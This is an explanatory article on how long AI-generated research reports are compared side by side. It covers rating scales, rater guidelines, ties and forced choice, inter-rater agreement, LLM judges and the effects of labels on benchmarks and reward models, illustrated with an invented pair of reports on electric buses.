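# Side-by-side comparison of long AI-written reports: scales, rater instructions and agreement between raters

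## What a side-by-side comparison asks of a rater

In a side-by-side comparison, or pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same query and judges which is better. The rater is usually a person, but can also be a large language model, called an LLM judge. Some public websites use this method when they ask visitors to vote between two anonymous chatbots. AI developers now also use it to compare research reports of several thousand words, with citations, that AI systems have written from sources they found themselves.

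Deep research systems write such reports. OpenAI launched one inside ChatGPT in February 2025 and said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it could work through hundreds of online sources in tens of minutes. Google, Perplexity and others offer similar products. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, describes how these systems work as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising, whereas an ordinary search-and-summarise tool goes through its sources once. Typical requests are broad. In its user guide, *Deep research* (2025), OpenAI suggests asking for a comparison of three password managers by certifications, adoption and cost, or for a report on how coming banking rules may affect the capital ratios of large international banks. It also tells users to check the underlying sources before relying on the result.

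### Why long reports are hard to grade

A grader can check a solution to a maths problem against a reference answer, which is known to be correct. A request for a report on banking rules has no such answer, because many different reports could answer it well. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single model answer rarely contains everything relevant. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market. One estimates total demand up to 2050 and tests how much the estimate changes under different assumptions. The other divides older consumers into groups and looks for business opportunities in each. Both are valid answers to the query.

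A rater could still check the facts one by one, but there are a great many. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies and then compared every claim with the companies' official filings. The memos ran to only 900–1,200 words but averaged 48 to 63 claims each, depending on the agent. The filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but 37–41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim, and nothing in the text marked which claims these were. If one of a memo's fifty claims is wrong, a rater who checks ten at random has a one in five chance of finding it.

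Many deep research reports are longer than that. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), a study of a tool that writes literature reports, found that the tool's reports were 1,500 to 4,000 words long and typically had 74 to 78 in-text citations.

Checking facts also doesn't reveal what a report has left out. To measure omissions, Huang and colleagues had to build a separate list of relevant knowledge for each of 144 research questions, drawing on Wikipedia. The lists average about 300 items. The best of the 16 systems they tested scored 57% on a combined measure of how broadly and how deeply its reports covered the list. The shortfall doesn't necessarily mean the reports were poor, since the systems never saw the lists and a good report may reasonably leave things out. A human rater normally has no such list and has to notice what is missing from a text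 that may read well without it.

Raters also need to know what counts as quality. In the Google paper *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked raters to consider helpfulness, which is roughly how well the report's content serves the user, and comprehensiveness, which means that no key information is missing. They also mention long chains of logic as a difficulty. A recommendation near the end may depend on an assumption made several pages earlier, and a rater who has forgotten the assumption can't judge the recommendation.

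Even experts who consider all of this differ in how much weight they give each quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, compared experts' overall preferences with their ratings of separate qualities. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Two careful raters can therefore disagree about the same pair of reports without either having made a mistake.

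### Scoring one report or comparing two

In pointwise rating, an alternative to side-by-side comparison, the rater reads one report on its own and scores it, say from 1 to 5. Its weakness is that raters use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, found that raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. If a generous rater happens to score one system's reports and a strict rater scores another's, the first system can come out ahead even if its reports are no better. In a side-by-side comparison, the same rater judges both reports in one sitting, by the same standards.

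Hwang and colleagues give the other usual reasons for comparing reports side by side. Raters don't have to learn and apply exact definitions of each criterion. People find relative judgements easier than absolute ones, particularly when there is no single correct answer to anchor the scale. A comparison can also bring out a small difference between two reports that would both have received a 4 if rated separately. These reasons are plausible, but Hwang and colleagues go on to question how much we can learn about any one quality from an overall preference.

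A side-by-side comparison produces a winner even when both reports are poor, so, as Wu and colleagues note, a preference alone can't establish that either report meets the essential requirements of the task. Their benchmark therefore uses separate scores to check requirements and comparisons to judge which report contributes more. Comparisons are also more numerous than scores, since nine systems answering one query need nine scores but form 36 pairs.

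### One judgement from start to finish

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* includes the full guidelines that Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave to 16 raters, all with at least a master's degree. With these guidelines, a reader can follow a single judgement closely.

A side-by-side comparison begins with a query and two reports that answer it. Lv and colleagues discarded weak candidates and kept the two best, reasoning that an easy pair reveals little about fine differences. Other projects pair reports at random. For example, *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a platform from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, sends a user's query to two randomly chosen systems.

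The rater sees the query at the top of the page and the reports side by side under neutral labels, "Report 1" and "Report 2". The software removes the models' names so that raters can't vote for a company they like. It also shuffles which report gets which label, separately for each pair, to guard against position bias, the tendency to prefer an output because of where or when it appears. Shuffling doesn't remove the bias, but it keeps the bias from favouring the same system every time.

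Under the guidelines, the rater next notes what the query requires, including its sub-questions, scope and format, then reads the first report to the end, and then the second. The rater compares them only on a second pass, to avoid deciding based on the opening paragraphs. Lv and colleagues suggest 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flag any judgement that took under three minutes. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes over each set of three reports.

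Neither time budget allows a full check of the facts. If two reports have 75 citations each, a rater with a quarter of an hour has six seconds per citation, even without spending any time reading the reports. In practice, a label mostly reflects an informed reading with perhaps a few spot checks, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an audit.

The rater now gives the label. Lv and colleagues use a forced choice, in which the rater must pick a winner and may not declare a tie. *Deep Research Comparator* offers four options: the first report, the second report, a tie, or "both are bad". Other projects use a graded preference scale, which also records how strongly the rater prefers the winner. Lv and colleagues also ask the rater for a reason of one to three sentences, for auditing, and let the rater state a level of confidence.

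A second rater then judges the same pair without seeing the first label. This double scoring, which Han and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both did for every pair, shows how much a label depends on who gave it. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label. Statistics such as kappa and alpha correct that share for agreement by chance. Lv and colleagues collected at least three labels per pair, but the cost of expert time limits how many labels a study can collect. Hwang and colleagues paid about $31 an hour, or roughly $25 for one rater to read three reports once.

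The last step is to aggregate the verdicts. When several raters have judged one pair, the researchers need a single label. Lv and colleagues take the majority, and drop the pair if there is still no majority after a fourth rater. Researchers then combine labels from many queries into a result about whole systems, most commonly the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a system wins against a named opponent. Evidence that is good enough for a system-level conclusion like this may be far too weak for an instance-level one, which is a verdict on one particular pair of reports.

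### Who uses the labels and what a bad one costs

Developers use comparisons to choose between systems, often between versions of their own. Han and colleagues compared a basic version of their research system with OpenAI's on 205 queries and got a win rate of 39.4%, which rose to 69.1% when they added two techniques. An LLM judge made these comparisons, after the team had tested it against human labels. Random labelling mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. If a system should win 70% of its comparisons but raters get one label in five backwards, its measured win rate will be about 62%. Adding queries makes this measurement more precise but doesn't correct the error, so a developer may drop a change that was worth keeping. A bias that all the raters share is worse, because it can make the weaker system win.

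A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. For long reports, the scorer is now usually a language model, because people are slow and expensive, and benchmark makers use human labels to check this automated judge. Hwang and colleagues list twelve benchmarks that tested their scoring against human judgements, six of which used pairwise preferences. These tests treat the human label as correct, so when the label is wrong, a judge that got the pair right is marked wrong. A judge that shares the raters' weaknesses, such as favouring longer reports, also gets credit it doesn't deserve, and the agreement figure doesn't show this.

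The third use is in training. A reward model learns from human preferences to score outputs, and its scores then steer the training of another model. Lv and colleagues trained a similar model on more than 5,000 queries, each with a pair of reports labelled to show which one people preferred. Their model writes grading criteria for a query. It gains a point when the criteria give the preferred report the higher score, and loses a point otherwise. The finished model then supplies the criteria for grading the reports a research system writes during its own training. A reversed label rewards criteria that rank the pair the wrong way round. Scattered errors of this kind among thousands of pairs probably do limited harm. A consistent bias is more serious, because if raters favour long reports, training on their labels rewards padding.

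### Two invented reports

An invented pair of reports can show how grading schemes differ. Suppose a city's transport office is thinking of replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. It asks a deep research system five things: what the buses cost to buy, how far they run in winter, what charging equipment they need, how long the batteries last, and what other cities have learned.

Report A is clear and short, at about 1,200 words. It answers the questions about price, winter range and charging, and has no faulty statements. It doesn't cover battery life or other cities.

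Report B is three times as long and answers all five questions. It also has six minor faults. Two figures are slightly out of date, one year is wrong, one citation leads to the wrong page of the right website, one bus model has the wrong name, and one sentence is hard to follow. None of these faults changes the answer to any of the office's questions.

A rater who checked only the facts would find fault only with Report B, while a rater who used only a checklist of the five questions would find fault only with Report A.

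## Graded preference scales and how their steps are defined

A rater comparing the two bus reports must decide how to weigh two missing topics against six small faults, and then how strong a preference to state. Han and colleagues wrote a rule that determines both. On most other graded scales, raters make these decisions themselves, and the guidelines only describe what each step means.

### The Google scale

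Han and colleagues say they based their scale on helpfulness and comprehensiveness because these are the two most common measures for long answers from language models. A helpful report satisfies the user's intent, is easy to understand (fluent and coherent), is accurate, and uses appropriate language. Raters may search the web if they need to understand the query better.

Each quality has five levels. For helpfulness, the rater counts the statements that fall short of the four criteria. For comprehensiveness, the rater counts the missing key points.

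| Level | Helpfulness | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Very | Every statement is helpful | Hard to find anything to add |
| (no qualifier) | 1–2 statements have minor issues | Hard to find a major point to add; a few minor ones would be nice |
| Mostly | 1–2 statements have serious issues, or 3–5 have minor ones | 1–2 major points missing |
| Somewhat | More than 2 statements have serious issues, or more than 5 have minor ones | More than 2 major points missing |
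| Not at all | No statement is helpful | More than 5 major points missing |

Some of these definitions overlap or are ambiguous. A report that lacks six major points fits the two lowest levels of comprehensiveness, though Han and colleagues presumably meant three to five points for one and six or more for the other. A report with one serious fault and six minor ones fits two levels of helpfulness. A "statement" could be a sentence or a single claim. Almost no report can be rated at the lowest level of helpfulness, because one useful statement is enough to rule it out. A report with three serious errors and a report with thirty are therefore both Somewhat Helpful.

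The rater then compares the two reports on each quality. Report A is Much Better if it is both more helpful and more comprehensive. It is Better if it wins on one quality and the reports are equal on the other. It is Slightly Better if it is more helpful but less comprehensive. In all remaining cases the reports are About The Same, and the same logic applies when B is ahead. Written out in full, the rule has nine cells:

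| | A more comprehensive | Equally comprehensive | A less comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A more helpful** | A Much Better | A Better | A Slightly Better |
| **Equally helpful** | A Better | About The Same | B Better |
| **A less helpful** | B Slightly Better | B Better | B Much Better |

Only the middle cell is a tie. Han and colleagues don't say outright that "more helpful" means "at a higher level of helpfulness", but this is the natural reading because their annotation screen includes a rating of each quality next to the overall preference.

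### Grading the bus reports

Report A has no faulty statements, so it is Very Helpful. It omits two major topics, which makes it Mostly Comprehensive. Report B has six minor faults and is only Somewhat Helpful, but it answers all five questions and is at least Comprehensive. A is more helpful but less comprehensive than B, so the label is "A Slightly Better".

The transport office asked five questions and might find it odd that the rule favours the report that answered three of them. The number of faults in B also hardly affects the label. If B had no faults, the reports would be equally helpful and B would be Better. A single wrong year lowers B to Helpful and makes A Slightly Better, and the other five faults don't change the label further.

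A rater could also reach a different result by applying the first criterion of helpfulness, satisfying the user's intent. The office wanted to know about battery life, so a rater might reasonably call Report A less helpful. Report B is then better on both qualities and is rated Much Better. The five levels don't fit this reading well because they count faulty statements, not omissions, but the definition of helpfulness allows it. Two raters could agree on every fact about these reports and still give labels four steps apart on a seven-label scale. Overlap of this kind may explain some of the disagreement in Han and colleagues' data, where two raters' scores matched 69% of the time.

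### What the rule implies

When one report is more helpful and the other more comprehensive, the more helpful one always wins. In the table of nine cells, A wins across the top row and B across the bottom row, regardless of which is more comprehensive. Comprehensiveness determines the winner only when the reports are equally helpful, so a developer who counts wins and ignores their strength is using it only as a tie-breaker.

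The strength of the label gives comprehensiveness more influence, and the order of the steps limits how much. Score each comparison +1 if A is ahead, 0 if the reports are equal and −1 if B is ahead. Let *h* be the weight of helpfulness and *c* the weight of comprehensiveness. A's total is then:

- Much Better: *h* + *c*
- Better: *h* if A is ahead only on helpfulness, *c* if A is ahead only on comprehensiveness
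- Slightly Better: *h* − *c*
- About The Same: 0

Han and colleagues don't state any weights, but if we assume that the two qualities add up, the order of their labels limits the possible weights for helpfulness (*h*) and comprehensiveness (*c*). Slightly Better ranks above About The Same only if *h* − *c* is positive, so helpfulness must weigh more than comprehensiveness. Better ranks above Slightly Better in every case only if *c* is larger than *h* − *c*, so helpfulness must weigh less than twice as much as comprehensiveness. For example, weights of 3 for helpfulness and 2 for comprehensiveness give totals of 5 for Much Better, 3 or 2 for Better, and 1 for Slightly Better.

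By the same arithmetic, Better covers two results of unequal value. The results would be equal in value only if the two weights were equal, but then *h* − *c* would be zero and every conflict would be a tie.

The label also doesn't reflect how large the differences are, so "Much Better" can mark a smaller gap than "Better". Suppose one report has no faults and needs no additions, while a second has one minor fault and lacks one minor point. The first is better on both qualities, so it is rated Much Better, although few readers would care which one they got. If the second report instead covers everything the first does but has a dozen serious errors, the first is rated only Better, although the second may be unusable. Anyone who reads "Much Better" in the ordinary sense will misunderstand the results.

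The same problem arises when the criteria conflict. Read literally, the rule ranks a single flawless paragraph above a thorough report with one wrong date. If a rater instead added up the levels, from 1 for the lowest to 5 for the highest, the paragraph would get 5 for helpfulness and perhaps 1 for comprehensiveness, while the report would get 4 and 5 and win easily. A sensible rater would probably not call the paragraph helpful at all, but the result would then depend on the rater's judgment rather than on the rule.

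The levels of helpfulness count faults without regard to the report's length, so a longer report can get a lower rating even if its fault rate is the same. If two writers each make one minor fault in every 20 statements, a report of 40 statements has two faults and is Helpful, while a report of 120 statements has six and is only Somewhat Helpful. The investment memos that Luo and colleagues checked had around 50 claims in about 1,000 words. At that density, a 4,000-word report would have around 200 claims. Either could have at most two minor faults and still be Helpful, which is a fault rate of about 4% for the memo and 1% for the longer report.

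A longer report also has more room to cover the major points. When a long report is compared with a short one written with equal care, the long one will probably be more comprehensive and the short one more helpful, and the rule then favours the short one. In practice the effect is probably weaker, because raters with limited time won't find every fault. A rater who notices one fault in six would find only one in the 120-statement report and would rate it Helpful.

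Guidelines can avoid the length problem by telling raters to judge the effect of the faults and not their number. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, using the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. An answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that gets the date and city right but names the wrong team. The higher-ranked answer has twice as many mistakes, but it correctly names the winner, which is what the user asked for. Han and colleagues' distinction between minor and serious issues serves a similar purpose, but only roughly, because their scale cannot show that one serious error is far worse than another.

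A clear advantage of the Google rule is that two raters who judge both comparisons the same way must give the same label, because the label doesn't depend on each rater's own sense of what "much better" means. Scales that rely on that sense give raters more freedom to report what they think, but the labels are harder to compare across raters.

### Scales on which raters judge the strength themselves

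*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from NVIDIA, is a good example of recent practice. It contains more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three to five independent raters for each pair. The answers are short, averaging about 1,700 characters, and raters had to skip any prompt that called for more than 2,000 words. The dataset therefore shows how a careful project defines the steps of its scale, but it doesn't show how well those steps work on long reports.

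Raters choose one of six labels, which rate either answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They also score each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the guidelines tie the labels to the gap between the two scores. A gap of up to one point means slightly better, one to two points means better, and two points or more means much better. The ranges overlap, so a gap of exactly one point allows two labels. The guidelines also describe slightly better as the label for minor differences and matters of personal taste. Better covers cases where both answers are correct but one is significantly clearer. Much better applies when, for instance, one answer is entirely correct and the other has a major mistake.

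These guidelines would probably reverse the verdict on the bus reports, which favored A under the Google rule. Report A leaves two questions unanswered, which fits a score of 3 ("partially helpful"), while B fits a 4 ("mostly helpful"). That one-point gap makes B "slightly better" or "better". Under another line in the guidelines, an answer is "much better" if it follows all the instructions and the other doesn't, which would favor B more strongly. The strength of the preference is debatable, but B wins either way. A result such as "raters preferred system A" can therefore depend on which guidelines the raters had.

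The labels also depend on who hires and trains the raters. The company Scale AI supplied the raters for NVIDIA's general, science and coding questions, and their combined verdicts cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. A second company, Translated, supplied the raters for other languages, and their verdicts cluster near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the questions in other languages may have been easier, so the answers differed less. The data can't separate these explanations, so for now it would be unwise to compare the share of "much better" labels in one project with the share in another.

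Earlier projects defined strength of preference differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of short summaries, used a nine-point scale on which raters recorded how confident they were that one summary was better. A rater's confidence can differ from how much better they think it is. If two reports are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, a rater can be certain which is better but think the difference is tiny. A rater may also be unsure which report is better overall when one has much better analysis and the other has much better evidence.

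The OpenAI team also adjusted for differences in how raters used the scale. For each rater, it estimated the confidence level above which that person's labels would match the researchers' own 80% of the time, so a 7 from one rater could be treated as equivalent to an 8 from another. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training a reward model, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

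In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), raters compared answers that a language model had written, with references, after searching the web. The task resembles deep research, but each answer was only about a paragraph long. Raters used five labels: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". They applied these labels to several separate qualities, including coherence and the amount of unsupported information, before giving a final verdict on usefulness. For training, the researchers used only the final verdict and merged "much better" with "better", which discarded the strength of each preference.

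*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, provides the best evidence that the steps carry information. Meta's raters had to pick a winner and then choose one of four degrees: significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained a reward model on these choices and tested how often it picked the same winner as the raters on pairs it hadn't seen, where guessing would match them 50% of the time. For helpfulness, the model matched the raters on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked significantly better, 67.5% of those marked better, 60.9% of those marked slightly better, and 54.7% of those in the lowest category.

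The reward model's accuracy falls at every step, so raters weren't choosing the degrees at random. The low figures could partly reflect the model's limits, but Meta reports that human raters also agreed with each other more often on clearly different answers. The lowest category is less informative than it could be because it mixes the size of the difference with the rater's confidence. Raters have to choose it both when they see a negligible difference and when they can't decide between two very different answers.

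For deep research reports, Wu and colleagues apply a five-level scale separately to each of about eight criteria per query. For the two reports on Japan's elderly consumers, one criterion might involve weighing the scenarios against the consumer groups. An LLM judge gives 0 for a tie, and 1 for a slight advantage or 2 for a substantial one to either report. A report can have a slight advantage even if the other has some local strengths, but the advantage is substantial only if those strengths don't offset it. As on the Google scale, opposing strengths can weaken the label, but here the judge has to weigh them, so a large strength in either report can outweigh a small one in the other.

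The strength of preference in these grades is less stable than the direction. Wu and colleagues had a model judge every comparison twice, with the reports in opposite orders. Across 6,783 such pairs of judgements, the model chose the same direction (A, B or tie) in 91.1% of cases but gave exactly the same grade in only 76.1%, so in about 15% of cases it picked the same winner but graded the strength differently. In a smaller pilot, the same model judged identical inputs twice, and only the strength changed in about 9% of cases. People may behave differently, but the study can't show whether they do because its human reviewer chose only between A, B and a tie.

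| Scale | Labels | What the strength refers to | If neither seems better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 7 | Which of two qualities each report wins | About The Same |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | Gap in helpfulness | Choose the shorter answer as slightly better |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 9 | Rater's confidence | Rater can express indifference |
| Nakano and colleagues | 5 | Size of the difference | Equally good |
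| *Llama 2* | 8 | Size, with uncertainty in the lowest degree | Pick one as "negligibly better / unsure" |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 per criterion | Size, after weighing opposing strengths | Tie |

### Ties and forced choice

A rater may want to declare a tie because the reports are equally good or equally bad, because they have different strengths that the rater can't weigh against each other, or because the rater is unsure. A single tie label doesn't show which reason applied. Han and colleagues keep conflicting strengths out of the tie category by deciding such cases in favor of helpfulness. Wu and colleagues tell their judge that two reports aren't tied merely because both have advantages.

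When raters must choose a winner, their results don't show how often two reports are equally good. Suppose two systems answer 100 queries. System A's report is better on 30 of them, system B's is better on 10, and the other 60 pairs are equally good. Raters who can declare ties will report 30 wins for A, 10 for B and 60 ties. Raters who must choose, and who pick at random when they see no difference, will report about 60 wins for A and 40 for B. They would report the same figures if A were clearly better on 60 queries and clearly worse on 40. The forced-choice results therefore can't distinguish a case where the choice of system matters for 40 queries from one where it matters for all 100.

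Adding degrees of preference to a forced choice recovers much of this information. On Meta's scale, most of the 60 equal pairs would fall in the lowest category, where a researcher could find and discount them. Lv and colleagues' plain forced choice has no such category, although their optional confidence rating may partly serve the same purpose.

When two answers seem tied, Wang and colleagues tell raters to choose the shorter one rather than pick at random, and to mark it slightly better. In the invented example, if A's reports were always shorter, A would win 90 to 10. If B's were always shorter, B would win 70 to 30, even though A wrote the better report three times as often as B. The instruction makes raters more consistent with each other, but it does so by turning every tie into a vote for the shorter report. The scale can't separate these votes from real slight preferences, because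 both are marked "slightly better".

The NVIDIA dataset does contain zeros, but they record split votes over small differences rather than ties. Wang and colleagues average the three labels that agree most closely and round the result to a whole number. They discard any pair on which those three labels are more than two points apart. Under these rules, a zero results only when two raters find one answer slightly better and the third finds the other slightly better. Lv and colleagues, who take the majority, would have declared a winner from the same three votes. Wang and colleagues leave pairs scored zero out when they train their reward models.

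Some designs split the tie label to show whether the reports were any good. *Deep Research Comparator* offers "both are bad" next to an ordinary tie. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, use four labels: A is better, B is better, both are equally good, and both are equally bad. They had a language model apply these labels to pairs of worked solutions to maths problems, not to reports, in order to train another model to recognise unreliable reasoning. They split the tie because a tie between two sound solutions teaches something different from a tie between two flawed ones.

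Wang and colleagues give raters a related option, "Neither response is valid", for cases where both answers are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. Raters can use it only if both answers score 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. If even one rater chooses it, the researchers drop the pair from the dataset. This keeps bad pairs out of training, but readers can't tell from the finished dataset how often both answers failed.

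"Bad" needs a definition too. Nakano and colleagues defined it, in a simplified set of instructions, for cases where a rater judged a single answer on its own. A bad answer was about as helpful as no answer, and a very bad one was worse than none, for example because it was very misleading. This standard would carry over well to research reports, because a user who relies on a misleading report about battery life may end up worse off than one who never asked.

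Splitting the tie label, however, gives information about quality only when the reports are tied. Meta solved this in its safety data by collecting a separate safety label for every pair, whichever answer won. In 18% of the pairs the preferred answer was safe and the other wasn't, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe.

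## Written instructions for weighing one quality against another

Which report a rater prefers depends partly on the written instructions. Some projects give raters detailed definitions and a rule for conflicts between qualities, while others ask little more than which report the rater likes better.

### Four qualities in order of priority

Lv and colleagues gave their 16 raters an unusually detailed guideline. Raters pick the report that, taken as a whole, better meets the need behind the query, and they compare the two reports on four qualities:

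| Quality | Counts in favour | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Answers every sub-question; follows the requested structure | Drifts off topic; answers an easier question; ignores a constraint |
| Usefulness | Concrete facts and figures; citations a reader can verify; clear takeaways | Vague generalities; padding; restating the query |
| Completeness | Balanced coverage; counter-evidence where relevant; depth on the central question | One-sided treatment; missing sub-questions; lists without analysis |
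| Coherence | Clear logical flow; consistent terms and timeline | Contradictions between sections; repetition; sudden changes of topic |

Accuracy isn't one of the four qualities in the table. Well-evidenced claims count towards usefulness and contradictions count against coherence, but a plausible false statement that fits the rest of the report has no obvious place. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors before the raters saw them, which may be why they didn't give accuracy a separate heading. Subtle errors would still get through that screening. On the Google scale, by contrast, accuracy is one of the four criteria of helpfulness.

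Lv and colleagues set no weights, because they want the labels to show how people trade the qualities off on different queries. But they do set priorities for when the qualities conflict: alignment, usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order. They reason that a fluent, well-organised report is of limited use if it doesn't answer the query.

These two instructions are hard to reconcile. If the order applies to every conflict, a small lead in alignment outweighs a large lead in everything else, and the labels reflect the researchers' trade-off instead of the raters'. But Lv and colleagues also call the order a tie-breaker and ask for a holistic judgement, which suggests that raters should use it only when they can't otherwise decide. Either reading is reasonable, and nobody can tell from a label which one the rater followed.

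On the second reading, raters compare the reports on each of the four qualities before they choose. If a rater keeps choosing the longer report because of its length and says so in the written reasons, an auditor can spot the habit. The guideline warns against favoring length and against several similar habits, such as rewarding headings and bold text or counting citations.

Lv and colleagues require raters to pick a winner because, in pilot studies where raters could declare ties, the ties clustered on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. They give no figures for this. *PreviewDiff* (2026), a study of image and video generation, also leaves ties out, for a similar reason. Its raters often chose them when comparing styles, which tended to look alike.

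Forcing a choice only moves this noise into the votes, though. If three raters see no difference and each choose at random, one report still gets a majority. The rule of dropping pairs without a majority can therefore remove such pairs only if the number of votes is even. The optional confidence rating is a better safeguard because the lead annotator audits every low-confidence pair, but it works only if raters fill it in.

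### Why the bus reports get opposite labels

In the invented example, Report A answers three of the transport office's five questions without a fault, and Report B answers all five with six minor faults. B wins under the guideline of Lv and colleagues, because alignment comes first and unanswered sub-questions count against it. Under the Google rule, A is Slightly Better.

Both rules settle conflicts between qualities by ranking one first, but that quality covers different things in each. Han and colleagues rank helpfulness first and judge it by counting faulty statements, so a missing answer affects only comprehensiveness. Lv and colleagues rank alignment first and define it by what the user asked, so missing answers count immediately and faults matter only if the reports are equally aligned.

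Both rules are reasonable. An office that will copy figures straight into a budget should worry more about wrong figures than visible gaps, while missing answers matter more to an office that will check the figures anyway. In this example the faults are too small to affect the decision, so B seems the better choice. But if B gave three times the true figure for battery life, a rater who applied the priority order literally would still have to choose it, because it would still address all five questions.

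The table also lists missing sub-questions under completeness, which is another reason raters might choose different labels. A rater who counts the gap only there could call the reports equally aligned, since both stay on topic, and move on to usefulness. B would probably still win because it has facts on two more topics. But a rater who cares most about reliable figures could choose A before reaching completeness.

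The wording of the query matters too. If the office had asked only whether to switch to electric buses, without mentioning battery life, a rater might treat battery life as something a knowledgeable reader would expect. The gap would then be a matter of completeness, and A would have a better chance. The same gap in the same report can therefore count first or third, depending on how detailed the request is.

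### Asking raters for their own preference

Hwang and colleagues left the weighing to their experts, who read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. The researchers then turned each ranking into three pairwise results. The instructions specifically asked the experts to use their own preference. Two experts could therefore follow the instructions and still give gold to different reports, if one cared more about errors and the other about gaps.

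*Deep Research Comparator* also leaves the weighing to the voter. The 17 people who tested it, a mix of university students and industry researchers, wrote most of the queries themselves, which is an advantage because they knew what they wanted to find out. Lv and colleagues had a language model compose their queries from a network of linked topics, so their raters had to judge how well a report met a need that nobody had. In a later part of their study, Hwang and colleagues asked each expert to write five questions on a topic they knew intimately, partly to make sure that the person judging an answer fully understood what the question required.

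Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, tested its product by paying 17 researchers with PhDs to ask questions in their own fields and grade the reports that Elicit and five competing tools produced. The researchers gave each report an overall score from 0 ("useless, low quality") to 10 ("very useful, high quality") rather than voting between two reports. They also answered separate questions about each report's main answer, its most important claims and the time it would save. Elicit describes no other guidance for the overall score beyond the labels at the two ends of the scale.

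Asking raters for their own preference is the right way to learn what users like. It is less suitable for finding out which report is better by an agreed standard, because the standard changes with the rater. A developer also learns little from a medal about why a system lost.

### One overall verdict or several separate ones

A medal is a holistic verdict, in which the rater weighs everything together and gives a single judgement. In a derived verdict, the rater or LLM judge assesses qualities separately and a formula combines the results. The Google rule is derived because the overall label follows from the two comparisons. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, also uses derived scoring. An LLM judge reads two reports together and scores each from 0 to 10 on a list of criteria covering comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

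When a verdict is calculated from separate scores, readers can see what decided it and recalculate it with other weights, which they can't do if a judge only names a winner. Wu and colleagues weight responsiveness (how well the report fulfils the request) and evidence at 30% each, and insight and readability at 20% each. OpenAI's system finishes first with 83.1 points. LongCat, a system from Meituan, where several of the researchers work, comes second with 82.6. LongCat leads on insight but trails on evidence and readability. If evidence counted for 20% and insight for 30%, LongCat would win by 82.3 to 81.9. Both sets of weights are defensible, so the ranking of the top two is close to arbitrary. Readers can find this out only because the researchers published the separate scores.

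You.com's DeepConsult benchmark is a more extreme example. The company sells a deep research product called ARI, and *Benchmarking ARI*, its announcement of the benchmark, reports that ARI beat OpenAI's system on 76% of 102 business queries and lost on 14%. OpenAI's o3-mini model judged each pair of reports six times, three times in each order, and ARI needed at least four votes to win. A judge that always picked the report shown first would split its votes three to three, so position bias alone can't produce a win. This is a sensible precaution, but You.com wrote the test and selected the queries for a comparison that its own product won.

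Other developers have since used DeepConsult and reported separate results for instruction following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. *FS-Researcher* (2026) compares reports from its own research system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a fixed set of reference reports. The system won every comparison on instruction following. On writing quality it won only 20%, tied 42% and lost 38%, mainly because the judge marked it down for dense terminology and citations. The two qualities therefore had different winners in 38% of comparisons. Given the same reports and judgements, a rule that put instruction following first would give the system a win rate of 100%, while a rule that put writing quality first and used instruction following to break ties would give it 62%.

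Separate criteria also let a project choose a suitable method for judging each quality. *LiveResearchBench* (2025), another benchmark for research reports, uses checklists, scores for single reports, side-by-side comparisons or a tree of criteria, depending on the quality. Wu and colleagues similarly apply all 669 of their criteria for responsiveness to one report at a time, since a rater can tell whether a report covers battery life without seeing a second one. They use all 165 of their criteria for reasoning and synthesis to compare two reports, because it is hard to say in advance how deep an analysis should be.

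Finally, an overall preference is poor evidence about any particular quality. Hwang and colleagues tested an LLM judge that scored how much of the necessary content each report covered. On 60 pairs in or near the experts' own fields, the coverage scores picked the same winner as the experts' overall preferences only 25% of the time. The scores agreed with the experts' separate ratings of coverage 58% of the time, so checking them only against overall preferences would have understated how well they measured coverage.

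The main argument for a holistic verdict is that a formula counts only the qualities on its list. Elicit's test may illustrate this. Its reports averaged 7.3 out of 10 overall, against 6.1 for ChatGPT's, yet the two were almost level on the accuracy of their main claims, at 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5. In their comments, the researchers praised features that neither score measured directly, such as better tables, more scholarly sources and exact quotations behind the citations. If those features made the reports more valuable, they belonged in the overall score. But bias could also explain the gap in overall scores, because the researchers knew which tool had written each report. Elicit had asked them to run the competing tools themselves. It was also paying them, and had used the same people in several rounds of testing. It acknowledges the last two problems, and says that the researchers justified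 their ratings and sometimes scored competitors higher.

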